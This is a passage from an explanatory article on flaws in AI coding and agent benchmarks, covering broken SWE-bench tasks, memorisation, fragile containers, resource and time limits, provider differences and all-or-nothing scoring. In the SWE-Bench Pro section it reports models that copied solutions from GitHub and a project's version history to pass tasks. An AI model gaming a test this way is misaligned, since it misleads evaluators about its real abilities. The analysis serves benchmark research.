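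The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. On 8 July 2026, OpenAI published its own audit of the benchmark. An automated filter analyzed the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Two groups then reviewed those tasks separately. In the first, AI agents ran tests and inspected the projects' code, and a researcher made the final decision. This group judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five experienced engineers reviewed each task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%.

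OpenAI summarised the result as about 30% and withdrew its five-month-old recommendation of the benchmark. The figure could be too low, because neither group looked at the 445 tasks the filter had passed. It could also be too high, and outsiders cannot easily check. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, complains that OpenAI published its findings without the verdict for each task.

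### Can 30% of the tasks be impossible?

In the audit, OpenAI also counted tasks as broken if their tests check too little. Those tasks are easier to pass than they should be, so the audit does not show that 70% is the highest possible score. The broken tasks whose main fault was different had over-strict tests, missing requirements or misleading instructions.

| | Agents and a researcher | Five engineers per task |
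|---|---|---|
| Judged broken | 200 (27.4%) | 249 (34.1%) |
| Mainly thin tests | 30 (4.1%) | 69 (9.4%) |
| Other faults | 170 (23.3%) | 180 (24.6%) |
| Highest score if nobody can pass the tasks with other faults | 76.7% | 75.4% |

The top-scoring model passed 587 tasks (80.3%), which is above both limits. Even if it passed every other task, it must have passed 26 to 36 of the supposedly impossible ones. If it passed 95% of the other tasks, it passed about a third of the supposedly impossible ones. Many of these tasks were therefore possible, at least for that model.

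Models may pass hidden tests for unstated requirements by guessing well. If a test requires one of two equally natural choices, half of all competent solvers will pass, so a task can reject good solutions without being impossible.

In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) estimate how many benchmark tasks have tests that would reject a correct repair. They had two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each task's instruction and tests, imagine competent developers who had seen neither the tests nor the original repair, and judge whether every correct repair those developers might write would pass. A task counted as over-strict only if both models found that some reasonable repair would fail. Among tasks that human reviewers had already classified, the models flagged 89% of the over-strict ones and 4% of the sound ones. They flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified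 and 35% of those in SWE-Bench Pro.

On average, the 30 best submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the other tasks. If models also passed 31% of the over-strict tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, the limits in the table would rise to about 83% or 84%, and a score of 80.3% would no longer be surprising.

Aggarwal and Hu also checked whether the tests caused the failures on flagged tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 loosened the parts of the tests that went beyond the instruction, and 61% of 2,186 previously rejected repairs then passed. Loosening any test lets more wrong work through, so they also made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the rejected repairs on those tasks then passed. The difference suggests that many of the rejected repairs on flagged tasks were correct, but 61% is an upper limit on that share. One loosened pylint test, for example,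 would have accepted any absolute path containing "pylint", including wrong ones. Claude Opus 5.5 was also one of the two judges, so the experiment is not fully independent of the original flags.

Another explanation is that models have memorized the solutions. The projects in SWE-bench are public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI's auditors considered almost impossible. Those tasks account for 6.2 percentage points on the 500-task benchmark. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a new parameter named `edit_only`, which is not explicitly requested in the issue. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1 or 4.2.

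OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, for up to 15 turns about each task. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some tasks. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini recited the new rule for valid usernames in Django and the line numbers where it belonged. These were the most striking examples, so they don't show how many tasks the models had memorised. But memorisation helps more on a task with an unstated requirement than on a sound one, because a model can't work out the missing name through skill alone.

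Memorization explains less on SWE-Bench Pro. In February 2026, OpenAI found fewer and milder cases of it there, and no model reproduced a complete repair word for word. But models could also look up the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some had copied solutions from a project's version history, which is why Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June. Dan and colleagues describe a model that copied solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it passed. With GitHub blocked, it passed only 237 of those tasks. The difference of 114 is several times the 26 to 36 tasks that need explaining, so copying could account for all 26 to 36 if the model that scored 80.3% had similar access.

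Finally, the reviewers may have flagged too much. In *Good Benchmarks*, Bercovich (2026) recalls an AI judge that called an instruction insufficient because a test assumed a person would be shorter than three metres. Aggarwal and Hu's judges could not see the projects' code, where a developer might have found the missing convention. That may help explain why they flagged 35% of SWE-Bench Pro as over-strict, while OpenAI's two groups put the figure for all faults except thin tests near 24%.

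The available evidence doesn't show how much each explanation contributes. "30% broken" is a reasonable estimate of how many tasks have a fault, but it is a poor guide to how many a model cannot pass. As in Humanity's Last Exam, the faults mattered more as scores rose. If the best model, which scored 80.3%, passed 95% of the sound tasks and those with thin tests, about four-fifths of its failures were on tasks with the other faults.

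### The makers' repairs

In October 2026, Scale AI and the AI developer Reflection AI released a corrected version, which Dan and colleagues describe. After automated audits flagged suspicious tasks, 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the flags. The project repaired 391 of the original 731 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. About half of the 480 tasks repaired or discarded, which made up 66% of the original set, had defects in the grading software or the environment rather than the instruction.

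Unstated requirements were the main problem in 141 of the 480 tasks, and contradictions between the instruction and the tests in another 15. These 156 tasks make up 21% of the original benchmark, which is close to OpenAI's figures when thin tests are excluded. Most of the repairs for unstated requirements added a short statement of what the tests already enforced, such as an exact value or the order of a list. One task, for example, was to write code that lists the applications installed on a Mac. If an application's name was unreadable, the code had to use the name of the application's folder instead. Two AI systems reported "Sample.app", but the test required "Sample". The new instruction includes the requirement to remove the ".app" ending.

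If a test checked behaviour that the reference solution added, the engineers described that behaviour in the instruction instead of loosening the test. They did not say how to program it. If a test depended on how the author had written the code, they discarded the task, because stating the requirement would have given away the solution.

Dan and colleagues tracked 27 of the tasks whose instructions had been repaired. Before the repairs, every AI system they tried had failed the same 18. Afterwards, all the frontier systems solved 15 of those. The other nine tasks could be passed even when the instructions were missing something, which fits the view that models often guess correctly.

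On the corrected benchmark, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4%, and the weakest of the 11 systems tested scored 87.2%. The rise from 80.3% does not show exactly how much the faults had lowered scores, because the models were newer and the makers had discarded some tasks. Models may also have memorised repairs that had been public for years. Still, the best models could do almost all the remaining tasks. Low scores had been part of the case for SWE-Bench Pro, but its makers now offer a version with much higher scores as the more accurate one.

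The makers also released a harder selection of 51 tasks, on which scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%. They chose tasks that at least two of five model families had failed, and removed three after expert review. A final review still led them to edit the instructions for 39 of the 51 tasks.

AI companies were slow to stop using the old benchmarks. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI still reported a SWE-Bench Pro score for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, with a footnote about evidence of memorisation, and that Anthropic attached a similar footnote to its results for Claude Opus 4.7. Both also reported results on internal tests that outsiders cannot inspect. More recent announcements highlight newer benchmarks. OpenAI's September launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, features Terminal-Bench 4.0. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the November launch of GPT-6.2 included results on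 FrontierCode 2.0.

### Making a task hard by deleting information

The faults in SWE-bench were accidents, but benchmark authors can also create unstated requirements on purpose. Bercovich reports that many Terminal-Bench task writers start with an instruction that works and then remove words until the models fail. He thinks this "doesn't really make it hard."

Suppose a model passes a task 90% of the time. The task's author then deletes two details. Each could reasonably be filled in two ways, and the tests accept only one of the two. If the model picks at random, it will now pass 22.5% of the time. Deleting a third such detail lowers this to about 11%. The programming is no harder than before, and a better programmer would have the same trouble, because nothing in the task favours one choice over the other.

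A task's author may not notice an unstated requirement, because someone who already knows the answer easily forgets which parts of it the instruction supplied. Bercovich also sees tasks that people built with an AI model and then removed pieces from, with no evidence that a solver could reconstruct those pieces from what was left.

The reference solution often shows that a task depends on unstated information. If the task is to find out why a server keeps crashing, a sound reference solution first runs commands to investigate and then repairs the fault. One that goes straight to the repair may be using information that only the author had. Another check is to restore a fact that was deleted from the instructions and run the models again. If the task becomes easy, it was testing whether the model knew that fact.

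### The case for leaving requirements unstated

Some unstated expectations belong in a test, because real work involves many of them. A customer who orders a payment system expects it not to charge people twice, but doesn't write that down.

jonathanpgabor, in *Maybe benchmarks should be broken?*, makes this case with a small experiment. He asked GPT-5 mini to write a minimal clone of git, the program that developers use to track versions of their code. The result passed some simple tests but had four problems. Two broke explicit instructions, and one was a defensible design choice. The fourth was serious: the program let users record and change files outside the project's own folder. Nothing in the instruction forbade this.

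A test for this fault would be over-strict by the audits' standards. The usual remedy is to add the requirement to the instruction, but he argues that if authors do this for every danger and special case, the task only measures whether a model can follow detailed orders. Software developers have to think of such things themselves, so models could improve on fair benchmarks without becoming correspondingly more useful at work. He also tried a stronger model, GPT-5.2-Codex, which still allowed the fault in 75% of a small number of runs.

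The corrected SWE-Bench Pro gives his argument some support. Once engineers had written the missing behaviour into the instructions, the best models solved nearly everything, and the benchmark could no longer test whether they would think of that behaviour unprompted. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, took the opposite approach with *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). It designed the benchmark to measure how well models infer what users intend and respect unstated constraints, which it says they struggle to do. The grading criteria cover the code's design and thoroughness as well as whether it works. When the benchmark was released in October, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%.

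A score like that could reflect a real weakness or graders enforcing their personal preferences. The git example raises the same doubt. One reader replied that a reasonable developer might leave this protection out of a first version, especially without knowing what the program was for. Deciding such cases requires a way to distinguish expectations a solver can infer from those it can only guess.

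### What a solver can be expected to infer

The existing code is the first place to look for unstated requirements. If a project reports every error in the same format, a new developer has good reason to use that format, even if the issue never mentions it. OpenAI gave its auditing agents access to each project's code so that they could tell which missing requirements a solver could infer from it and which were real omissions.

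Sometimes the existing code suggests a different answer from the one the tests require. Aggarwal and Hu describe a Django task about a form field that crashes when someone enters an enormous year. The tests require the repaired field to return the text "0-0-0", but for other invalid dates the field already returned whatever the user had entered. A careful developer would probably have followed that precedent and failed the tests.

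By this standard, the git example is a fair test. Git itself refuses to add files from outside the project's folder, so anyone asked to write a clone can copy that behavior, and the protection matters for safety. Requiring the name `get_annotation` fails the standard, because a programmer couldn't infer that name from the issue or the purpose of the feature.

Bercovich suggests a more general test, in which two experts read the instruction and each writes a grader without seeing the other's. If the task is well specified, any solution that passes one grader should also pass the other. Two experts on pylint would both check that the diagrams show type annotations, but they would not both require the same function name. For FrontierCode, the test is whether a second developer from the same project would set the same criteria. When an author defends a requirement as standard in the field, Bercovich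 asks for an authoritative source.

The corrected SWE-Bench Pro used a version of this test that takes less work. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, wrote a solution from the repaired instruction, and the repair was accepted only if that solution passed the hidden tests. Passing shows that a competent person can meet the requirements, but it is weaker evidence than Bercovich's test provides, because a single engineer may happen to make the same choice as the author.

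It also matters whether the model can ask questions. The scikit-learn user who reported the problem with the "copy" setting ended with a question, and the project's developers worked out the answer together. A programmer given that issue at work could ask whether to repair the setting or remove it. SWE-bench gives the model nobody to ask, so it has to guess. A benchmark could instead provide a simulated user who knows the missing details, and then failing to ask would be the model's fault. If the model has to work alone, the tests should accept solutions based on any answer a sensible colleague might have given.

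## Fragile environments and resource limits

A model can do everything right and still fail a task, even when the instruction is clear and the grader is fair. Its work depends on a container, a network connection and the servers that run the model, and a fault in any of these can end the attempt, which the grader then records as an ordinary failure.

### How a sound task fails

Running out of memory is a common cause of failure. A model that is compiling a large program may briefly need more memory than the container allows, and the system then shuts the container down, losing the work inside it. A slow download can use up the time limit. A website may have moved the page the model needs, or may show a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block automated visitors. The company that runs the model may cut off its answer halfway.

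Sometimes a benchmark's environment lacks software that the harness needs. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes repairs that the AI company Z.ai made to Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks. The containers lacked procps, a package of tools for managing running processes, and the harness Claude Code crashed without it. Z.ai reported that fixing this and other environment faults raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%.

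Buchanan and colleagues then audited the benchmark themselves and found 28 tasks that needed repairs. In 12 of them, something outside the task, such as a software package or a web page, had changed since its release. Eight had unreliable environments or too few resources. A broken environment can also raise scores. In one task, it left the grader with no correct result to check answers against, so the grader accepted wrong ones. The pass rate fell from 53% to 37% after the repair.

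### Random and systematic failures

Suppose a model always passes the same 80 of 100 tasks. If 6% of attempts crash at random, its average score drops to 75.2%, and the score varies by about 2 points from run to run. A weaker model that always passes 60 tasks drops to 56.4%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 18.8, and the models' order stays the same.

Other failures are systematic, because they depend on how a model works. Suppose two models would each pass 80% of tasks, but one tends to use large software packages and loses 12% of its attempts to memory limits, while the other loses 2%. They would score 70.4% and 78.4%, an 8-point gap between two equally good models.

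Averaging scores over several runs removes most of the noise from random crashes, but the average is still too low. Averaging does not help with systematic failures, which recur in every run.

### Anthropic's memory experiment

Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Container software has two memory settings, a *guaranteed allocation* that it reserves for the container in advance and a *kill limit* at which it shuts the container down. A container that briefly needs 3 GB can survive with a guarantee of 2 GB and a kill limit of 6 GB, but if both are set to 2 GB, the same peak ends the attempt.

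Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the company set both the guaranteed resources and the hard limit for each container to the recommended amount. Its scores did not match the official leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. The leaderboard's containers ran on a service that tolerates short peaks in resource use above the limit.

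Anthropic then ran the benchmark in six resource configurations, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. The strictest shut down a container as soon as it exceeded the recommended resources, and the most generous had no cap. The rate of infrastructure errors fell each time the limit was loosened, from 5.8% under the strictest setting to 2.1% at three times the recommendation and 0.5% without a cap.

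Between the strictest setting and three times the recommendation, errors fell by 3.7 points, but the score rose by only about 2, which is within the noise. Most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Between three times the recommendation and no cap, errors fell by another 1.6 points, but the score rose by almost 4. Even if every attempt saved from a crash had passed, they would account for less than half of that rise. Anthropic attributes the rest to approaches that only work with plenty of memory, such as installing large packages or running heavy test suites.

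The total gain was 6 percentage points. An evaluator could therefore make Terminal-Bench 2.0 look 6 points harder without changing a single task.

Extra memory up to about three times the recommendation mainly prevents crashes. Beyond that, it changes what the benchmark tests. In a task called bn-fit-modify, for example, the model has to fit a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables influence which others, with probabilities attached. Some models start by installing the usual Python packages for data science. This works with generous memory, but under a tight limit the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the model has written any of its solution. Other models program the mathematics themselves using only Python's standard library. This approach needs far less memory, so a tight limit rewards it.

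The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where the tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each, and the score was 1.54 points higher with five times the usual memory. Other Claude models showed the same pattern to different degrees, but Anthropic did not test other companies' models rigorously.

Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, provide that comparison. They ran 13 commercial models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, five times each, with the benchmark's memory and time limits and again without them. The average gain from removing the limits was 5.6 points, but it varied widely:

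| Model | With limits | Without limits | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7% | 74.6% | 11.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.9% | 83.1% | 9.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.6% | 66.3% | 2.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.6% | 43.4% | 1.8 |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash were practically tied with the limits, but GPT-5.2 was 8 points ahead without them. Each score has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the exact size of the change is uncertain. The limits also narrowed the gap between the best and worst of the 13 models from 41 points to 33, because the weakest models lost almost nothing to them. Those models would have failed most of the affected tasks anyway.

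### Time limits

Gupta and colleagues removed the memory and time limits together, so their results do not separate the effects of the two. But they report that most of the gain came from a handful of tasks on which models repeatedly ran out of time.

Buchanan and colleagues examined time limits alone, using Terminal-Bench 2.1, their repaired version. More than half of the failed attempts had reached the time limit. The share was 68% with Claude Code and 18% with Google's harness, Gemini CLI. Many of those attempts would have failed even with more time, so the researchers extended the limits to as much as 32 times the original.

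Extending the time limits changed a comparison between harnesses. Under the normal limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with OpenAI's harness, Codex, than with Terminus-2, a simple harness that Terminal-Bench uses as a common baseline. The longer limits closed most of that gap, and for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini they cut the gap from 30 points to 5. Most of Codex's advantage was therefore speed. That may matter to a user waiting for the result, but readers couldn't tell from the original scores that speed explained most of the gap.

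Under a time limit, scores also depend on things outside the model and the harness. Gupta and colleagues found that slow replies from the model's servers and repeated requests after errors used up time meant for solving the task. Tasks run on the same machine also shared its network connection, which slowed the downloads that nearly every task needs. Two evaluators can therefore set the same time limit but give the same model different amounts of working time. Anthropic noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because its servers were busier at some hours, but it did not measure the effect.

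In Terminal-Bench 2.0, resource limits were a smaller problem than faulty graders. Buchanan and colleagues repaired four tasks by changing only the environment or the resources, and pass rates rose by 2 to 12 points. On five tasks whose graders had rejected valid solutions, pass rates rose from 15% or less to more than 50%. Two of those five tasks also received more memory, so the grader repairs may not explain the whole increase.

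### Changing websites and CAPTCHAs

Benchmark makers can fix the contents of a container but not those of a public website. WebVoyager, a widely used benchmark, has 643 tasks on 15 live sites, including Amazon, Booking.com and Google Flights. In *Emergence WebVoyager*, Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) found more than 75 tasks with fixed dates, many of them now past. One task is to find a hotel in Bali for January 2024. Evaluators usually move such dates forward, but the new date affects the difficulty, since an agent may have to click through a calendar month by month. Location also matters, because the sports site ESPN shows or hides ice hockey on its front page depending on the visitor's country.

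Developers have dealt with these problems in different ways. Two teams counted CAPTCHAs as failures, and most others did not say how they scored them. The developers of the agent Browser Use dropped 55 tasks as impossible, although Akkil and colleagues considered many of them difficult but possible. Skyvern's developers dropped 8 tasks and made others easier, for instance by accepting a cookie recipe rated 4.5 stars where the original task required five. OpenAI removed an unknown number of tasks before reporting a score of 87% for its agent Operator.

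Akkil and colleagues measured 68.6% for Operator on their revised version of the benchmark. They had also replaced easy tasks with harder ones and required the agent to stay on the named website, so their result does not show that OpenAI's figure was wrong. Several of them work for Emergence AI, which makes a competing agent.

*Back to Basics* (2026), a paper on training web agents, gives a cleaner comparison because it reports one agent's score with and without troublesome tasks. The researchers removed 107 tasks from WebVoyager. Earlier teams had treated 48 of them as impossible, and another 16 had outdated wording. The remaining 43 were on the Cambridge Dictionary site, which showed a bot check on nearly every visit from the researchers' network. The agent scored 60.3% on the full set and 69.2% on the reduced set. It passed 17 of the removed tasks, so some of them were possible.

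When the same researchers removed 20 tasks on nine blocked sites from another benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, the score rose only from 25.7% to 26.1%. Blocking doesn't lower the score on tasks the agent would have failed anyway. They also saw more bot checks when they sent more requests from one address, and they waited two minutes between visits to a site. An evaluator who left less time between visits could get lower scores from the same agent.

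Other benchmarks have similar problems. *WebFovea* (2026) describes an agent that answered about 55 of 100 live-web tasks correctly in at least one run. In 13 tasks the reference answer was out of date or used a different definition, and 16 sites were unreachable from the developers' network. These problems could account for up to 29 of the roughly 45 failures, though the agent's own developers made the count. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) left out eight tasks from OSWorld, a test of using desktop programs, because of trouble with Google Drive accounts, and a ninth because a website had started blocking automated visitors.

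Benchmark makers can avoid these problems by building their own copies of websites. *TimeWarp* (2026), another benchmark for web agents, does not use the live web, partly because its makers expect anti-bot measures to become stricter. But Akkil and colleagues point out that copies often lack the pop-ups, elaborate date pickers and embedded pages that make real sites difficult, so an agent that scores well on a copy may not do as well on the real web.

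### The same model from different providers

Evaluators often test large models through a *provider*, a company that runs the model and returns its answers over the internet. If a model is open, meaning that anyone can download it, many providers may offer it under the same name.

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that a model's score can vary with the provider that serves it. Epoch ran several open models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, and changed only the provider. Averaged over four runs, every model's score differed between providers. The largest differences appear in a chart that The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes. GLM-4.6 scored around 80% through Together and Fireworks, but below 40% through Mancer and AtlasCloud. Guessing would give 25%, since each question has four options.

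Most of the causes Epoch lists have nothing to do with science questions. Some providers refused requests because too many had arrived at once. Others returned empty answers, or cut answers off before the length they advertised. Amazon's service did not receive the setting for how long one model should reason, so the model performed the same at all three reasoning levels. Fireworks did well when Epoch contacted it directly, but often refused requests that came through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers.

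The 40-point difference overstates the problem for published scores. Epoch was testing the providers, so it retried each failed request up to three times and counted it as a wrong answer if it still failed. For the results on its own benchmarking site, Epoch normally makes sure no errors remain. Small differences between providers may also be due to chance, since a score based on 198 questions has a lot of sampling error.

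Still, the faults do not affect all models equally. Epoch found that providers served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Evaluators want to test a new model as soon as it is released, which is when faulty service is most likely to make it look worse than its predecessor.

Moonshot AI, which develops the open Kimi models, reached a similar conclusion after users reported odd benchmark scores. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces many of these scores to wrong settings and also reports widespread differences between other providers' services and Moonshot's own. Moonshot sells access to its models, so it has a reason to criticise other providers, but Epoch's test supports the complaint. Moonshot now publishes checks that providers can run, with reference scores from its own service.

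### When coping with limits is a fair test

Real work also involves resource limits and failures. A program that needs 64 GB of memory is no use to a customer whose computer has 8 GB, and a good engineer checks the available memory before installing anything. People who use AI agents want them to cope when websites change or downloads fail. On this view, a benchmark that removes every obstacle overstates how useful a model will be.

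The argument holds for limits that are part of the claimed capability. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) asks agents to make a group of connected services respond faster. Agents may merge or split the services, but the whole system must not use more processing power or memory than before. Without this rule, an agent could give the services more of both. The capability *cua-speedrun* (2026) measures is how fast agents operate a computer. It excludes the time spent preparing and grading the task, so the measured time is mostly the agent's work. The results still depend on how quickly providers ran the models at the time.

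*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for limits on how much text a model may produce. A limit that stops the model early makes the score wrong if the benchmark is presented as a measure of the model's general ability to carry out cyberattacks. If it is presented only as a measure of that model with that harness and that limit, the score is right, but it may not apply to attackers with more money.

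The task instructions must also include the memory limit, because a model can't plan for a limit it hasn't been given. In bn-fit-modify, installing the large packages would have been a mistake if the model had been told that memory was tight, but without that information it would have been a reasonable choice that happened to fail.

Finally, the limit must be the same for everyone. A rule that kills any program using more than 2 GB of memory is stricter on a service that enforces it instantly than on one that tolerates short peaks. A model can also do more work in an hour on a fast server than on a slow one. That difference in speed may be fair when comparing finished products, since customers also have to wait, but it adds irrelevant difficulty to a test of programming skill.

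Breakdowns can be judged in the same way. An agent should be able to find a search box that a shop has moved, but no agent can succeed if the shop has stopped offering the product. CAPTCHAs are a poor test of any agent, because websites use them to exclude automated visitors. Akkil and colleagues call it unrealistic and ethically problematic to expect agents to get past them. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, propose letting a person help with obstacles unrelated to the ability under test. This is practical for a few long tasks, but not for hundreds of short ones.

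### What a benchmark should specify and report

Anthropic recommends that benchmark makers state the guaranteed allocation and the kill limit separately for each task, and choose them so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a kill limit of three times the recommended amount met this condition. Buchanan and colleagues instead raised overly tight limits to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the grader need. This guarantees that one correct solution fits, but other sensible approaches may need more memory. For time limits, makers can also publish results with much longer limits to show how much of a score gap is due to speed.

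Evaluators also need to decide how to score broken attempts before they see the results. In analysing why agents fail, Buchanan and colleagues set aside about 27% of attempts as infrastructure failures, while Gupta and colleagues counted every such failure against the model. If 27% of attempts break, a model that passes 60% of the rest scores 60% under the first rule and 44% under the second. Setting broken attempts aside can hide an agent's own mistakes. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of making programs run faster, excludes runs that an outside service interrupted but still grades those in which the agent used too much memory. A report should give the number of attempts in each group.

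Web benchmarks need relative dates, such as "20 days from now", and a stated location for the agent. When a task becomes impossible, Akkil and colleagues suggest removing it for everyone and recalculating earlier scores, so that developers don't each choose which tasks to exclude. *WebFovea* recommends storing a dated screenshot with each reference answer. Reports on any benchmark should name the provider, settings and benchmark version, because repairs like those in Terminal-Bench 2.1 can change the scores.

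Until evaluators publish these details, Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points on benchmarks like Terminal-Bench. That threshold applies when resources differ moderately. The results from Gupta and colleagues suggest that even a 10-point lead could come from the setup if one company enforces the resource limits strictly and another removes them.

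## Strict scoring rules

A benchmark with clear tasks, fair tests and a stable environment can still produce very low scores because of how its makers combine many checks into one result. A coding task may have hundreds of tests. The makers can report the share of tests a model passes, or they can use *all-or-nothing scoring*, which counts the task only if the model passes every test. Switching to all-or-nothing scoring can lower scores and widen gaps without changing the tasks.

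### The arithmetic of all-or-nothing scoring

If a task has n independent checks and a model passes each with probability p, it passes the whole task with probability pⁿ. The last column of this table uses 770 checks, the median number in ProgramBench, a benchmark described below.

| Chance of passing each check | 10 checks | 100 checks | 770 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 46% |
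| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.04% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | practically 0% |
| 80% | 11% | practically 0% | practically 0% |

Two models that pass 99% and 95% of individual checks are 4 points apart. If each task has 100 checks and a model must pass all of them to get credit, the same two models are 36 points apart, in the same order. But this all-or-nothing scoring hides differences between weaker models. Models that pass 95% and 80% of the checks are 15 points apart, yet both score near zero on whole tasks.

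If one of the 100 checks enforces an unstated requirement that no model can guess, the share of checks passed falls by only about a point, to 98% and 94%. The all-or-nothing scores fall from 37% and 0.6% to zero.

Real checks are rarely independent, because one mistake can cause many failures. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks with 100 checks each. Model A fails one check in every task, so it passes 99% of the checks and none of the tasks. Model B fails every check in five tasks and passes everything else, so it passes 95% of the checks and 95% of the tasks. The strict rule ranks B above A, even though A passes more checks. Which model is better depends on how serious A's failures are. Most users would prefer A if each failure were a misplaced space, but B if each one destroyed a file.

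### Rebuilding programs in ProgramBench

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives an AI agent a finished program and its documentation, and the agent has to write a new program that behaves the same way. The agent can run the original but cannot read its code. It has six hours, no internet access and a free choice of programming language. The 200 tasks range from small command-line tools to FFmpeg, which converts video and audio. John Yang told Snorkel AI that models had become so good at resolving single GitHub issues that the question was now whether they could build a large application.

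An AI agent that could read the original source code wrote the hidden tests by running the program with many inputs and recording the results. The makers kept only tests that the original program passed every time and a dummy program failed. Each task has between 224 and 14,645 tests.

The main score counts a task only if the new program passes every test. When the benchmark appeared in May 2026, all nine models scored 0%. Yang and colleagues also counted the tasks on which a model passed at least 95% of the tests. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, reached that mark on 3% of tasks, and six of the nine never reached it.

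All nine models tied on the main score, but their partial scores spanned 36 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 52.0% of a task's tests on average, GPT-5.4 passed 38.3% and GPT-5 mini passed 15.9%.

The strict rule hid how the models ranked, but the scores were low mainly because the programs were far from complete. Half of all runs passed fewer than about a third of the tests, and fewer than one in twenty passed more than 90%, so a slightly more lenient rule would have changed little.

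Yang and colleagues warn that a partial score, the share of tests passed, is not a reliable guide to how much of a program works, and that one failed test can point to a fundamental flaw. Weak tests can also inflate the share. In early versions, some tests checked only that the program ran without crashing, and a dummy program passed 18.5% of the tests on average. The makers then added a tool that flagged weak tests for the agent to rewrite, which cut the dummy's share to 3.7%. The pass rates of four leading models fell by 20 to 30 points, and their order stayed the same. The dummy's lower share is good evidence that the harder version was better, because a dummy program should fail, but the models' lower scores don't show this.

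### Were some ProgramBench tests unfair?

A forum post, *Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, argues that some tests check behaviour a model could not reasonably find. Its example is seqtk, a tool for analysing biological sequences. According to the post, the tests use two seqtk subcommands that the material given to the model does not mention. The post compares this to a program with a backdoor triggered by a secret string, which a model could type but has no reason to try.

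Yang and colleagues anticipated this objection. They accept that some tests may target obscure behaviour, because the agent that wrote them had seen the source code. They consider finding it part of the challenge, since the model can run the original program with any command. They agree that a test would be unfair if nothing in the documentation, help text or ordinary exploration revealed the feature. But they report that they reviewed all 200 tasks and found no such case, and no test that used an undocumented subcommand.

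If the post is right about seqtk, that audit missed at least one case. One faulty task out of 200 does not make the benchmark impossible, despite the post's title, and it cannot explain the zeros on the other 199. Under all-or-nothing scoring, however, the fault is enough to make a program fail the seqtk task. If 10 of 770 tests used the hidden subcommands, an otherwise perfect program would pass 98.7% and still fail. The argument that a model can run any command is also too generous to the benchmark, because it would also justify testing the backdoor.

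A weaker complaint concerns ignored tests, which do not affect the score. One task listed 79 tests, about a tenth of its total, as ignored because the original program had failed them. A reader of the post took this as a sign of a broken benchmark, but it shows that the control run worked as intended.

The first success came within a week. On 12 May, Lieret (2026) announced that GPT-5.5 had solved a task at two reasoning settings, using C at one and Python at the other. At least one task was therefore possible, and its tests did not depend on the programming language. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ProgramBench* page now covers 15 runs by 12 models and does not class the benchmark as saturated. The models in the launch results are several generations old, so those zeros are weak evidence of what the best models can do today.

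Nobody has measured how well people would do on these tasks. Yang and colleagues guess that an average task would take a person or a team days, weeks or months. If expert programmers would also score zero in six hours, a model's score of zero does not show that it is worse at the tasks than they are.

Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* offers 50 tasks of the same kind. Vetto says it found duplicated tests and other faults in the original, and that it aimed for fairer partial scores as well as greater difficulty. Because Vetto sells such tasks, it has a commercial interest in the comparison, so its claims are a reason to investigate the original but not evidence against it.

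### Easy questions and repeated success

Humanity's First Exam, released in November 2026, by contrast uses questions that are easy for people, like the earlier one about coffee mugs, but its main score requires a model to answer correctly every time.

The 544 questions form 136 families of four. Each family has one original question and three variants, which change details such as names or the layout of a picture but test the same skill. Kelly and colleagues had 18 models answer every question six times. They report several scores, two of which matter most here:

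- *pass@1* is the chance that a single attempt at a single question is correct.
- *Family pass^4*, called the family score below, is the chance that 16 attempts are all correct, four at each question in a family.

If a model answers question j correctly cⱼ times out of six, its score for the family is the product, over the four questions, of

C(cⱼ, 4) / C(6, 4),

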